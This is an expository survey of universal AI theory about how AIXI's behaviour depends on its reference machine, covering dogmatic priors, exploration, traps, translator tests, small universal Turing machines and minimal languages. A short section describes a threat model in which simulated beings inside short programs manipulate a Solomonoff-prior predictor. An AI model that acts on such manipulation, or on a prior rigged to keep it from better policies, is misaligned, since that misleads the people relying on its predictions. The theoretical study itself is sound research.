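AIXI can stop learning too soon on any universal machine, even one with no built-in threat. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 1/2, and the second gives 0 until some unknown cycle and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second button never giving a reward, and spreads the other 1/2 over the possible starting cycles, with most of it on early ones. Each cycle's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous cycle's.

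At the beginning, trying the second button once has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. Suppose the agent tries the second button again in cycle 100 and gets nothing. It now believes with probability 102/103 that the button will never pay. Another try is worth at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 from never trying, so the agent presses the first button from then on. If the second button starts to pay in cycle 150, the agent earns half of what it could for the rest of its life.

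*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, recalls that Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would avoid this in the long run. Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010. For every universal prior, there is an environment in which AIXI eventually settles at a value 1/2 below the best available. Orseau named this the good enough effect.

The remedy is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward justifies. BayesExp, which Lattimore designed, calculates how much information it can expect to gain by exploring. If that amount is above a threshold, which falls over time, it explores for as many cycles as its discounting gives significant weight. Otherwise it acts like AIXI for one cycle. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one environment at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a similar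 number of cycles, and then draws again.

Thompson sampling overcomes the dogmatic prior through random draws. With ε = 0.001, about one draw in a thousand is an environment without the threat. The agent then does whatever seems best in that environment, and eventually it deviates from π. If hell doesn't follow, the twins are ruled out. Leike proves that the agent is asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every environment with positive prior weight, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best value still attainable shrinks to zero. This guarantee holds for every universal prior, so it gives an acting agent something like the long-run safety that a predictor has.

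Thompson sampling's guarantee doesn't cover any finite period, and the extra exploration can lose a lot of reward. In another of Leike's examples, the agent faces 1,001 slot machines. The first always pays 0.99, one of the others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. An agent that maximises expected reward can stay with the first machine and lose 0.01 per cycle, or 10 over 1,000 cycles. Thompson sampling tries about 500 of the other machines on average before it finds the one that pays 1, and loses about 500.

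Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, introduce AIQI, an agent that explores more simply, by acting at random in a fixed share of cycles. It predicts its future reward without modelling the environment. Kim and Lee prove that the gap between AIQI's value and the best attainable value eventually stays below any margin chosen in advance. This result requires some randomness, because no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can guarantee a gap smaller than 1/4 in every computable environment. But AIQI never stops acting at random. Its hypotheses must also include a correct account of the rewards its own policy will produce, which Kim and Lee can ensure with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device.

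### Traps

Exploring can show an agent that a threat is false, but it is a terrible response to a threat that is true. Cohen and colleagues study agents that are asymptotically optimal in the strong sense, so that their gap from optimal performance shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. They prove that, for such an agent, any event either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about, assuming that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so restricted that no sequence of actions could destroy it.

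The proof first shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it tries some dangerous behaviour only ten times. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen and gives maximal reward forever after an eleventh try. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent has to make the eleventh try, and by the same argument the twelfth, and so on. If each try carries at least some fixed chance of destruction, the agent is certain to be destroyed eventually. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents with a weaker guarantee, which covers only the average gap over time. BayesExp and Thompson sampling are among the agents that try everything infinitely often.

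An agent stuck in a trap where all policies are equally bad still counts as asymptotically optimal, because the criterion compares it only with the best policy from its current position. Leike and Hutter had already objected that BayesExp must take actions even when it assigns a high probability to their being extremely harmful or dangerous.

One of Cohen's team wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he might be missing out. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring in a similar way. The child who won't jump and the AIXI that won't name the right bit both avoid an action because of a catastrophe they have never observed. The child is right because his beliefs about falling are good, but AIXI's beliefs about untried actions come partly from its reference machine. Adding exploration makes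 the agent less dependent on the machine by making it ignore predictions of catastrophe, including sound ones.

Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor, who might be human. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more that way. In the long run, Mentee gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. In a simulation with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. Its guarantee is weaker than those agents' guarantees, though, because Mentee may never approach the best possible policy. It also needs a mentor whom its users trust to avoid traps.

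### Environments that allow recovery

One can instead assume that the world has no traps. Leike calls an environment recoverable if an agent that behaves as badly as possible for a time and then switches to the best policy can expect a future value that gets arbitrarily close to that of an agent that behaved well throughout, as the switch comes later. In a recoverable environment with suitable discounting, Thompson sampling's average loss per cycle also shrinks to zero. This loss is measured against following the best policy from the start, so it would include any reward lost by falling into a trap.

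AIXI gains much less from the assumption that the world has no traps, because it can still believe in them. The dogmatic twins keep their weight in its prior whether or not hell exists, so the prior has to exclude such environments. Leike cites a case where this works, the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. These worlds have finitely many states, the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the agent always returns to every state eventually. If AIXI's prior covers only these worlds, and the agent looks further and further ahead as it ages, it ends up acting optimally. If its horizon stays bounded, a dogmatic prior can trap it even there, since returning from a bad state may take longer than the agent looks ahead.

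With this remedy, the agent is no longer meant to act well in every computable world. The assumption behind it also looks false in the actual world, where people and machines can break beyond repair. Cohen and colleagues warn that methods built on the assumption may fail catastrophically where it does not hold, because it rules out catastrophes.

### Are the bad machines too contrived to matter?

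An obvious objection is that nobody would choose one of these machines. A researcher who measures program length in an ordinary programming language gets no scrambling bits and no twins with inflated weights. Leike and Hutter accept that the machines are unnatural and hope their results will guide the search for a natural one.

The objection has some merit. Every universal machine has programs for the dogmatic twins, but on an ordinary machine the threat takes extra bits to write. If it takes 50, a twin has about 10^(−15) of its original's weight, and AIXI can ignore it. An equally short change to the program turns the threat into a promise of maximal reward after a deviation, so the two should roughly cancel. The dogmatic machine removes this balance by shortening the programs that make threats without shortening those that make promises.

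Still, universality does not guarantee the balance. Leike and Hutter proved that harmful machines exist, but their theorems leave open whether a language chosen for other reasons might favour some threats by accident. A small bias would add a few bits to a predictor's loss. It could harm AIXI far more if the favoured threat concerned an action the agent would otherwise have tried early.

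## What a good reference machine would have to satisfy

Finding a natural machine was already an open problem when Leike and Hutter published their harmful machines. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) called formally identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. In a combined ranking of 28 problems about induction and AIXI, he placed it second in importance and first in difficulty. He wrote that a solution would remove one of the two main criticisms of algorithmic information theory, the field that studies program length.

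In the same list, Hutter asks whether AIXI depends in any essential way on its parameters: the sets of actions and observations, the lifetime and the reference machine. He expected that it doesn't and ranked the question last in importance. Six years later, the dogmatic prior showed that AIXI does depend essentially on the reference machine.

Hutter's later work leaves the problem open. *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) still lists natural machines among the things that are unclear, and in 2015 Leike and Hutter wrote that "no answer is in sight". They added that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but only relative to the choice of machine. In its abstract of the 2024 textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Hutter, Quarel and Catt, Google DeepMind calls AIXI the "theoretical gold standard for intelligent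 behavior" and says that it learns to act optimally in unknown environments. Orseau showed in 2010 that this cannot be true of all computable environments, whichever machine AIXI uses. More recent work has not settled the matter either. Young's 2026 paper, for example, averages over all universal machines instead of choosing one.

Hutter suggested two ways to approach the problem. The ambitious one is to look for a single best machine. The modest one is to write down desirable properties, take the class of machines that have each property, and prove that at least one machine belongs to all the classes. Nobody has an agreed list of properties, but these are the main candidates:

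- Additive optimality: the machine's prior is at least a fixed fraction of every other machine's prior, on every string or history.
- Short translators: for some accepted machine U and some limit of c bits, the candidate can run U's programs after at most c extra bits, and U can run the candidate's programs after at most c extra bits.
- An interface for actions: what the machine returns in each cycle depends only on its program and the actions so far.
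- Room for equals: if the agent's world contains another agent as powerful as itself, the machine has a program that describes this world correctly.
- Resistance to simulated reasoners: programs containing simulated minds that want to influence the prediction have little of the total weight.
- No built-in bias: the machine does not make the programs for a particular object or policy shorter than they ought to be.

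People mostly want a natural machine to be unbiased, but nobody has said how short a program ought to be. The translator requirement is an attempt to capture lack of bias with something measurable.

### The translator test

Additive optimality excludes machine D, which needs every bit twice, but it excludes none of the three harmful machines. The dogmatic prior keeps a share ε of the ordinary prior, the indifference machine runs any ordinary program after m zeros, and the Gödel machine has exactly the ordinary prior.

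A limit on translator lengths in both directions looks stricter. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest testing a predictor's candidate machine in one direction, by whether an accepted machine can run a short translator for it. Leike takes this test from Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI and adds the reverse, that the candidate can run a short translator for the accepted machine.

Leike also derives upper bounds on the translator lengths of the harmful machines. In the table, U is an ordinary machine, K is the length of the shortest description on U, and PA is Peano arithmetic.

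| Harmful machine | Extra bits for U to run its programs | Extra bits for it to run U's programs |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic, policy π and threshold ε | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(PA) + a constant | 0 |

K(U) appears in every row because each of these machines contains a copy of U. A harmless modification of U would also contain a copy, so this term isn't a reason to reject a candidate.

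A dogmatic machine with the threshold ε = 1/1024 and the policy "always take action 0" passes this test, because the translators in both directions are short. It can run U's programs after at most 10 extra bits, because 2^10 = 1024. To simulate it, U needs descriptions of the number 2^(−10) and of the policy, which is about as simple as a policy can be. U also needs instructions for building the twins, but these are the same for every policy and threshold. Yet AIXI on this machine takes action 0 in every cycle for as long as it expects an average reward of more than 1/1024 from doing so.

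A stricter limit on the reverse translator helps, but it doesn't exclude all dogmatic machines. With a limit of 5 bits, a dogmatic machine with a threshold of 1/32 still passes. With a limit of 2 bits, a threshold of 1/4 passes, which is low enough to hold AIXI to a policy that it expects to earn 1/3 per cycle. Each bit taken off the limit doubles the reward that AIXI must expect from a bad policy for the machine to hold it to that policy. Even with a limit of one bit, a dogmatic machine can hold AIXI to any policy that it expects to earn more than 1/2 per cycle, and so keep it from finding a better one.

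The indifference machine does worse on the test. It needs about m extra bits to run U's programs, where m is the number of cycles in the agent's life, and a better translator would hardly help because all the machine's programs are longer than m bits. It fails under any reasonable limit if the agent lives for a million cycles, but passes if the agent lives for ten, because it then needs 10 extra bits, as many as the dogmatic machine.

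The Gödel machine satisfies any limit on the reverse translator, because it runs U's programs unchanged. To run the Gödel machine's programs, U needs only a description of the axioms of Peano arithmetic, which fit on a page. Failing to exclude the Gödel machine matters less, because it harms only AIXItl.

The test rules out a machine that works only if its builder knows the agent's lifetime in advance, but it allows one that can mislead AIXI forever. A reverse translator of 10 bits guarantees that every ordinary environment keeps at least 1/1024 of its weight, which is enough for a predictor but can be too little for an agent.

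### Translator lengths need a machine too

The test also has to start from a machine U that is already accepted. Leike concedes that this only shifts the choice to U, and the same test cannot justify U without yet another machine to start from.

The test is symmetric because it requires a short translator in each direction. If the dogmatic machine from the example above passes when the ordinary machine U is the standard, then U passes when the dogmatic machine is the standard. Researchers who accept U and researchers who accept the dogmatic machine could then approve each other's machine and still regard their own as the natural one. The test can show that two machines are close to each other, but not that either is a good choice of reference machine.

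Accepting every machine close to one already accepted also fails to limit the choice, because the lengths of chained translators add up. A hundred steps of 10 bits each can end at a machine 1,000 bits away from the first one.

Perhaps the relations among all machines could determine a centre, without anyone having to choose a first machine. The forum post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks what it means that a formal version of Occam's razor has a free parameter. One commenter imagines a space of programming languages in which the distance between two languages is the length of the interpreter, and probability flows between them. Another replies that this resembles finding the stationary distribution of a Markov chain, and that not every chain has one. Markus Müller's 2010 attempt failed for this reason.

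### Reading the agent's actions

Most research on program length concerns machines that print a string. AIXI needs a machine that also reads the agent's actions, without looking ahead. Any machine proposed for prediction can meet this requirement with an added tape that supplies each action when the agent takes it.

Adding actions means that someone must choose how to encode them, a choice that a predictor never faces. Hutter notes that two actions and two observations are enough, because the agent and the environment can send anything longer as a series of bits. But if there are eight possible actions, someone still has to decide which of them is 000 and which is 101. An environment that rewards only 000 may well have a shorter program than one that rewards only 101, so the labels can affect what AIXI tries first. The indifference machine does its damage entirely by swapping these labels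 at random in every cycle.

Hutter also mentions a different design, in which the machine prints the actions together with the percepts and AIXI conditions on the actions it has taken. An action can then be evidence about which program is running. Suppose the prior contains only two programs with equal weight. One prints "left" and a reward of 1 in every cycle, and the other prints "right" and a reward of 0. An agent that chooses left becomes certain of a reward, because its action has ruled out the second program. When the actions arrive on an input tape, choosing one gives the agent no evidence about which program is running. The same basic machine can thus give two different priors, depending on whether it reads the actions or prints them.

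A reference machine that works well for prediction may still work badly for AIXI, even if the agent's only task is to predict. In 2009 Hutter listed as an open question whether AIXI predicts sequences as well as Solomonoff's method does. The dogmatic agent that predicts one bit in three correctly shows that on some machines AIXI does not.

### Other agents as powerful as AIXI

When two copies of AIXI play a game against each other, each is part of the other's environment. AIXI is incomputable, but its hypotheses include only environments that a program can generate, so neither copy has the true environment among its hypotheses. The theorems about learning assume that the true environment is among them, so they no longer apply. Hutter calls this the grain of truth problem. He ranked it first in importance among his 28 problems and thought a satisfactory solution should be worth a Nobel prize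 or a Turing award.

Adding more environments to the class doesn't seem to help, because an agent that averages over the larger class is harder to compute than the environments in it, and so tends to fall outside the class again. Hutter suspected that this happens for most classes and perhaps for all.

Leike's thesis offers a formal solution that uses a reflective oracle, which Kim and Lee also use. The oracle answers questions such as whether a given program prints a 1 with probability above 1/2. A program with access to the oracle could query it about itself and then do the opposite of the answer, which would make any fixed answer wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the rules allow either answer.

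Leike uses such an oracle to build a class of environments large enough to contain the agents that reason about it. Agents that use Thompson sampling over this class learn to play approximate Nash equilibria in any computable multi-agent environment. In an approximate equilibrium, no agent can gain more than a small amount by changing only its own policy.

If this requirement is binding, the reference machine must have an oracle, because every ordinary universal machine fails the requirement. But the oracle does not determine which programs are short. Leike observes that any Bayesian mixture over environments without recovery, including one over an enlarged class, is open to dogmatic priors if its weights can be arbitrary.

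There is also more than one possible oracle. Suppose two programs each query the oracle about whether the other prints a 1 with probability above 1/2, then print a 1 if the answer is yes and a 0 if it is no. An oracle that answers yes to both programs is correct, and so is one that answers no to both. A designer who adds an oracle to solve the problem of equals must therefore choose the oracle as well as the machine.

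### Reasoners inside short programs

A program of modest length can specify simple physical laws and run them for an enormous time. In principle, the world it simulates could produce intelligent beings. If these beings worked out that someone elsewhere was making decisions with a Solomonoff prior, they could try to manipulate that person. They would make their world's output match the person's data up to an important moment, and then change it to whatever served their purposes.

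Some researchers consider this a serious danger. A program that models the real source of the data has to specify the laws of the real world and where in that world the data come from, which may take many bits. The beings' program also has to specify laws and a place where the output appears, but not which data to copy, since the beings can work that out themselves. If this saves enough bits, their program gets more weight than the correct one.

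Others think this danger is unlikely to matter, because the beings would have to arise in a world with a short program, guess which reference machine the predictor uses, and have enough computing power to reproduce its data. They would also have to divide their output among all the predictors they might want to influence, leaving less weight for each.

The argument is hard to settle for any particular machine, because nobody can compute which programs have the most weight. The usual limit on total loss still holds for a manipulated predictor, but it does not protect an agent that acts irreversibly on a single wrong prediction. A machine on which the real world had a short program would reduce the danger, but finding one would require already knowing a great deal about the world.

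### Why performance cannot rank the candidates

Choosing the reference machine with which AIXI earns the most reward requires first choosing the test environments and how much weight each one gets. Legg-Hutter intelligence takes its weights from a reference machine, so using it for this test would require having already chosen one.

The two-lever example shows the problem on a small scale. AIXI on machine A pulls the left lever first, and AIXI on machine B pulls the right one. These are their expected total rewards over two cycles:

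| | Scored with A's weights | Scored with B's weights |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI on machine A | 1.94 | 1.06 |
| AIXI on machine B | 1.06 | 1.94 |

Each agent wins on its own machine, as AIXI always does.

Leike and Hutter prove that the disagreement can be almost total. Whichever machine is used for scoring, the policy with the lowest possible score is one they call AIXI's "twin sister", which tries to minimise reward and is as hard to compute as AIXI. But a computable policy can copy its actions for the first k cycles from a stored table, and it scores almost as badly when k is large because discounting gives later cycles little weight. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow this computable policy, and AIXI with that prior then gets nearly the lowest possible score.

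The same thing works in reverse, with the agent fixed and the scoring machine chosen to make it score badly. The machine can give 99.9% of the weight to an environment where the first action AIXI takes leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while a policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

Any computable policy can also come arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable machine. Leike and Hutter point out that this includes the policy of doing nothing.

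Pareto optimality is a standard that doesn't involve weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and this holds on every universal machine. However, every other policy is also Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

To see why, suppose that some rival beats a policy π in this sense. Then there is a history after which the two policies choose different actions. Now take an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as π does, and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse than π there, which contradicts the supposition. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only needs to contain a finite history and a single action. Leike and Hutter call such environments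 "buddy environments", since every policy has some that prevent a rival from beating it.

Asymptotic optimality is more demanding, and it doesn't depend on the weights. Leike concludes that it is the only objective and nontrivial standard for an agent that must handle all computable environments. But it can't be used to choose between reference machines, because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal on any universal machine, while Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal on all of them.

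### How much bias to keep

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, had already objected to the scoring. Shane Legg and Hutter had written that any universal machine could be picked, since changing the machine alters complexity by at most a constant, although they warned that the choice could affect how agents compare. To show that some restriction is necessary, Hibbard built a machine that gives one chosen environment the one-bit program 1 and runs ordinary programs only after n + 1 zeros. With n = 10, the chosen environment has half the weight, and all the others together add at most 1/1024 to an agent's score.

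One way to avoid favouring any environment would be to weight them all equally. This is impossible for infinitely many environments, so Hibbard uses a finite model. He cites an estimate that the universe contains at most 10^90 bits of information, and models environments as machines with a limited number of states, giving equal weights to all machines of the same size. He also assumes that a state never recurs, which he justifies by the second law of thermodynamics. Under these conditions, he proves that all agents have the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

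The proof pairs each environment that gives a reward of 0 for a certain action in a certain state with one that gives 1 there and is otherwise identical. An agent can't distinguish the two before it reaches that state, and it never returns to that state, so it can't learn from experience which reward to expect. The same is true of every state and action, so all rewards are equally likely at each step, whatever the agent does. Past experience then doesn't help predict the future, and intelligence is useless. A reference machine must therefore have some bias, and "no built-in bias" can only mean no bias of the wrong sort.

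A weaker form of the requirement is neutrality between good and bad outcomes. Leike mentions that it is natural to choose a symmetric prior, so that the policy of acting at random scores 1/2. One such prior gives every environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which each reward r becomes 1 − r. This looks promising because a threat of hell is then matched by a promise of heaven.

A symmetric prior can still be dogmatic. Suppose each twin behaves like its original while the agent follows π, then gives a constant reward forever after the first deviation: 0 if the agent's average reward so far was above 1/2, 1 if it was below 1/2, and 1/2 otherwise. The mirror image of a twin is then the twin of the original's mirror image, so the prior can give the twins most of its weight and remain symmetric. But once AIXI has earned an average of 0.6 by following π, it expects a reward of 0 forever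 after any deviation, so it does not switch to a better policy that earns 0.9.

Hibbard's own fix is to write the environments in an ordinary programming language. Programs have a fixed amount of memory and no recursion, so each has finitely many states. A lower limit on program length prevents a few very short programs from dominating the score. An upper limit keeps the number of environments finite, so longer programs need not get less weight. Hibbard argues that they might even deserve more, since the environments are the questions in an intelligence test and longer programs make harder questions. Because actions and observations are numbers and the language includes arithmetic, similar actions will often have similar results, as they do in the physical world, and an agent can learn from similar situations.

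This gives a usable test but doesn't identify a natural machine. The lower limit on length doesn't exclude a language in which every program that begins with a 1 runs the same environment, which then gets half the weight at every length. In the repair, only the word "ordinary" excludes such a language, and that word is as undefined as "natural". Different ordinary languages also give different weights. If AIXI used this prior, it couldn't learn any environment that only a program longer than the upper limit can describe.

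Hibbard writes that built-in arithmetic biases the environments toward similarity with the physical world, and he regards this bias as an advantage. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* thinks that every language has a similar bias: English toward explanations that involve minds, Turing machines toward discrete cellular automata, and some other possible language toward continuous mathematics. Hibbard concludes that a definition of intelligence ultimately rests on the intuition people develop by using their minds in the physical world.

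## The smallest machines and the most economical languages

Hibbard's test relied on an intuition about which languages are ordinary. Size is easier to agree on, because anyone can count a machine's instructions. It also seems relevant, because a machine needs instructions to encode a bias. The machine that predicts darkness after a thousand sunrises has to store both the sunrises and the darkness, and a machine with two dozen instructions has no room for them.

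The smallest universal machine cannot be an ordinary machine with a bias added, because removing the addition would leave a smaller universal machine. The dogmatic, indifference and Gödel machines are all built this way, so none of them can be the smallest. This proof does not cover a bias that comes from the basic instructions themselves. Machine B could favour Switch merely because its few instructions happen to suit that pattern.

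### Records for small Turing machines

A Turing machine works on a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol. At every step it looks at one square, and a table determines what it writes there, which way it moves, and which internal state it enters next. The table has one entry for every combination of state and symbol, so the number of states times the number of symbols measures the machine's size. Claude Shannon asked in 1956 how small a universal machine could be. Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, survey the search that followed, and these are the records they list:

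| States | Symbols | Table entries | Found by | Bits needed to pick out the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 30 | Neary and Woods | 178 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | Neary and Woods | 156 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | Neary and Woods | 135 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | Rogozhin | 142 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | Rogozhin | 135 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | Kudlek and Rogozhin | 156 |
| 2 | 18 | 36 | Rogozhin | 223 |

The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible tables with P entries, which is the number of bits needed to pick out one of them. Each entry either halts the machine or names a symbol, a direction and a state, so there are 2P + 1 possibilities per entry and (2P + 1)^P tables. Once everybody accepts this kind of Turing machine, the builder of a 24-entry machine still has about 135 bits to choose. That is far too few to store a thousand random bits, but a dogmatic machine needed a translator of only ten bits to hold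 AIXI to a bad policy, so 135 bits leave ample room for a harmful choice.

Two machines share the record for the smallest known universal machine, at 24 entries, and nobody knows whether a smaller one exists. Pavlotskaya proved that no machine with 3 states and 2 symbols is universal if it reserves one entry for halting. Most sizes between her 6 entries and 24 are unresolved. Neary and Woods point out that nobody can claim to have the smallest universal program without clearly defining the model and proving a matching lower bound.

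Stephen Wolfram's machine with 2 states and 3 symbols has only six entries in its rule table. In 2007 Wolfram offered $25,000 for a proof that it was or was not universal, and Alex Smith, a student in Birmingham, won the prize that year. Smith's proof starts the machine on an infinite tape with a pattern that never repeats. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt objected that similar reasoning would imply that a class of machines known to be too weak is universal. Smith replied that those machines would need somebody to restart them, while his construction restarts its machine automatically. The dispute is largely about how much the starting pattern may contribute to the computation. Neary and Woods leave the machine out of their lists. They report that Pavlotskaya claimed, without publishing a proof, that no machine of this size is universal. Her claim concerns machines that can halt, though,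 so it does not cover Wolfram's, which never halts.

A machine can look much smaller than it is if some of its complexity is in a pattern already on the tape or grid. That pattern could also contain a bias. Neary and Woods built a machine with 2 states and 4 symbols that is universal if a fixed word repeats forever on each side of the input. In 1977 Kleine-Büning and Ottmann described a machine with 2 states and 3 symbols that moves around a two-dimensional grid and never writes anything. The grid holds endless copies of the program, and the machine stores its data as its distance from each edge.

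### Tiny machines and long inputs

Most of the record machines don't run the programs of other Turing machines directly. Marvin Minsky's machine of 1962, with 7 states and 4 symbols, simulates 2-tag systems, which are simple schemes for rewriting strings. A 2-tag system looks at the leftmost symbol, adds a string that depends on it at the right-hand end, and then deletes the two leftmost symbols. With the rules a → bc, b → a and c → aaa, the string aaa develops like this:

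```
aaa → abc → cbc → caaa → aaaaa
```

Every Turing machine has a 2-tag system that can simulate it, so a machine that can run all 2-tag systems is universal. But someone has to translate a program into a tag system before the machine can run it. The original translation, by John Cocke and Minsky, wrote the contents of the tape in unary, as rows of identical marks, so a 20-bit number can take about a million marks. If coin flips fill the tape, the 20 bits have a weight of 2^(−20), while a row of a million marks has a weight of at most 2^(−1,000,000).

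Neary and Woods found better translations, so the small machines no longer need exponentially more time than the machines they simulate. This does little for AIXI's prior, which depends on program length, not running time. Even their most efficient simulators may use several times as much tape as the original machine. A machine that requires every program bit to be written twice only doubles the length of each program, but that is enough to prevent it from being additively optimal.

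That doesn't prove that the record machines fail in the same way, because some tape that no designer has considered might work as a shorter program. But the prior includes every tape, and a proof of universality describes only what a machine does with a correctly encoded program, which almost no random tape contains. How the machine handles the other tapes can greatly affect its prior, and the designers had no reason to study it.

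In *What can we learn from universal Turing machines* (2021), Margenstern builds a larger machine meant to be easy to understand. With unary numbers, such a machine can find the right instruction by crossing off one mark for each item it passes. Margenstern prefers binary numbers because they are shorter, but the machine then needs extra instructions to lay out powers of 2 and convert each number back into marks. So shorter programs can require a larger machine. The best compromise depends on which programs one expects to run, which is what a prior is supposed to specify. Margenstern also admits that "easily understood" has no formal definition, the same problem that "natural" has.

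### Binary lambda calculus

A language designed for short programs avoids these long inputs. Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, presents two. Binary lambda calculus, which John Tromp invented in 2004 to give Kolmogorov complexity a simple concrete definition, is a binary notation for the lambda calculus, a system in which everything is a function. It has these rules:

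```
00 M      a function with the body M
01 M N    the function M applied to N
10        the argument of the innermost enclosing function
110       the argument of the next function outwards
1110      the argument of the one after that, and so on
```

The shortest complete program is 0010. The 00 opens a function and the 10 is its argument, so the program returns whatever it receives. *Binary Lambda Calculus*, an online description of the language, also gives this 19-bit program:

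```
00   00   00   01      01      10   1110   110
λ    λ    λ    apply   apply   1    3      2
```

Each λ opens a function, so the program takes three arguments, x, y and z. Counting outwards from the innermost function, z is 1, y is 2 and x is 3. The program applies z to x and then applies the result to y. This makes a pair of x and y, from which z can select. If z returns the first of its two arguments, the result is x. The language builds strings from such pairs, each consisting of one bit and the rest of the string.

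An interpreter for binary lambda calculus, written in the language itself, takes 232 bits, or 29 bytes. Tromp's C version, an entry in the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure programs, takes 650 bytes. The interpreter reads one expression and applies it to the rest of the input, with no need for an end marker because the notation shows where the expression ends. The language is universal in the strictest sense because it can run any other machine's programs unchanged once an interpreter for that machine is placed in front of them.

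The theory's constants also become actual numbers. A version of the language that works with bytes can run programs in the tiny language BF using an 829-bit interpreter. *Binary Lambda Calculus* leaves the reverse translator as an exercise, so the interpreter covers only one direction of the translator test. A 167-bit program marks which whole numbers are prime, and a 55-bit program prints 65,536 ones, which the compression program gzip compresses to 344 bits.

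The language still has small biases that nobody put there on purpose. It represents the bit 1 by the function 000010, which takes six bits, and the bit 0 by 0000110, which takes seven. With B as the function for the chosen bit, this program ignores its input and prints that bit forever:

```
λ ((λ 1 1) (λ λ 1 B (2 2)))
```

In Tromp's language, a program for endless 1s takes 36 bits and one for endless 0s takes 37. Suppose AIXI has an action that always pays 1/2 and an untried action that leads to one of these two streams of rewards. If nothing else distinguished the two cases, the stream of 1s would have twice the weight of the stream of 0s. The untried action would then have an expected reward of 2/3 per cycle, so AIXI would try it. If Tromp had swapped the two functions that represent 0 and 1, the expected reward would be 1/3, and AIXI would never try it. Other programs for the same streams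 may change these weights, but a one-bit difference in program length can be enough to change what AIXI does.

### LISP and combinators

Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, used a version of LISP, a programming language whose programs and data are both nested lists. He added an instruction that reads the next bit of the input. Because his programs ran on real computers, he could measure their length and give explicit values for constants that theorems usually leave unspecified.

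Tromp avoided an instruction that reads a bit of input because, as *Binary Lambda Calculus* explains, the same expression would no longer always have the same value, since reading twice can give two different bits. This is less of a drawback for an agent's environment, because a similar instruction could read the agent's next action. A weakness of LISP is that its designer decides which operations are built in, and each decision shortens the programs that use those operations.

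Combinators need almost no vocabulary. They are functions with fixed rules and no variables, and two of them are enough to express every program:

```
K x y   = x
S x y z = x z (y z)
```

The second language in Tromp's paper writes K as 00, S as 01, and the application of one term to another as a 1 followed by both terms. In 2001 the linguist Chris Barker introduced two languages, Iota and Jot, based on only one combinator, which applies its argument to S and then to K. Iota writes this combinator as 1 and application as 0. In Jot, every string of bits is a program, including the empty string.

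Each of these languages can express the identity function, which returns its argument, as well as K and S. The table gives the number of bits each one needs:

| Function | Binary lambda calculus | Tromp's combinators | Iota | Jot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| K | 7 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| S | 23 | 2 | 9 | 8 |

The code for the identity is 19 bits shorter than the code for S in binary lambda calculus, but 6 bits longer in Tromp's combinators. The odds between the two functions' codes therefore differ by a factor of 2^25, or about 34 million, from one language to the other. Unlike the made-up machines A and B, these are two very economical languages by the same designer, and which of two basic functions is simpler still depends on which language is used.

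Jot's program weights also have an infinite sum, which is a problem for a prior. Each of the 2^n programs of n bits has a weight of 2^(−n), so each length adds 1 to the total. Jot would need a convention for marking where a program ends, and the choice of convention would change the weights. Jot also lacks input and output, which Barker added in a successor called Zot.

### Ranking machines by size

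In 2011, Laurent Orseau, who had used the "good enough effect" to show that AIXI can stop learning too soon, suggested two ways to choose a reference machine if one has settled on Turing machines. One could pick the smallest universal Turing machine. Or one could pick a universal machine that ranks all Turing machines in their "natural" order, by number of states, then number of transitions, then some alphabetical order. With the second option, the size of the reference machine itself would not matter.

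The difficulty Orseau saw with this is that too many machines have the same complexity. With 2 symbols and the option of halting in any entry, there are 25 tables with one state, 6,561 with two and 4,826,809 with three. If one ranks the tables by number of states and breaks ties alphabetically, those with three states occupy ranks 6,587 to 4,833,395. If a machine's weight is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, the first of these gets more than 700 times the weight of the last, and this may be only because L comes before R in the alphabet. Giving equal weight to all tables of the same size would remove this effect, and the result of Wood and colleagues allows a universal machine with such weights, provided the list consists of monotone machines.

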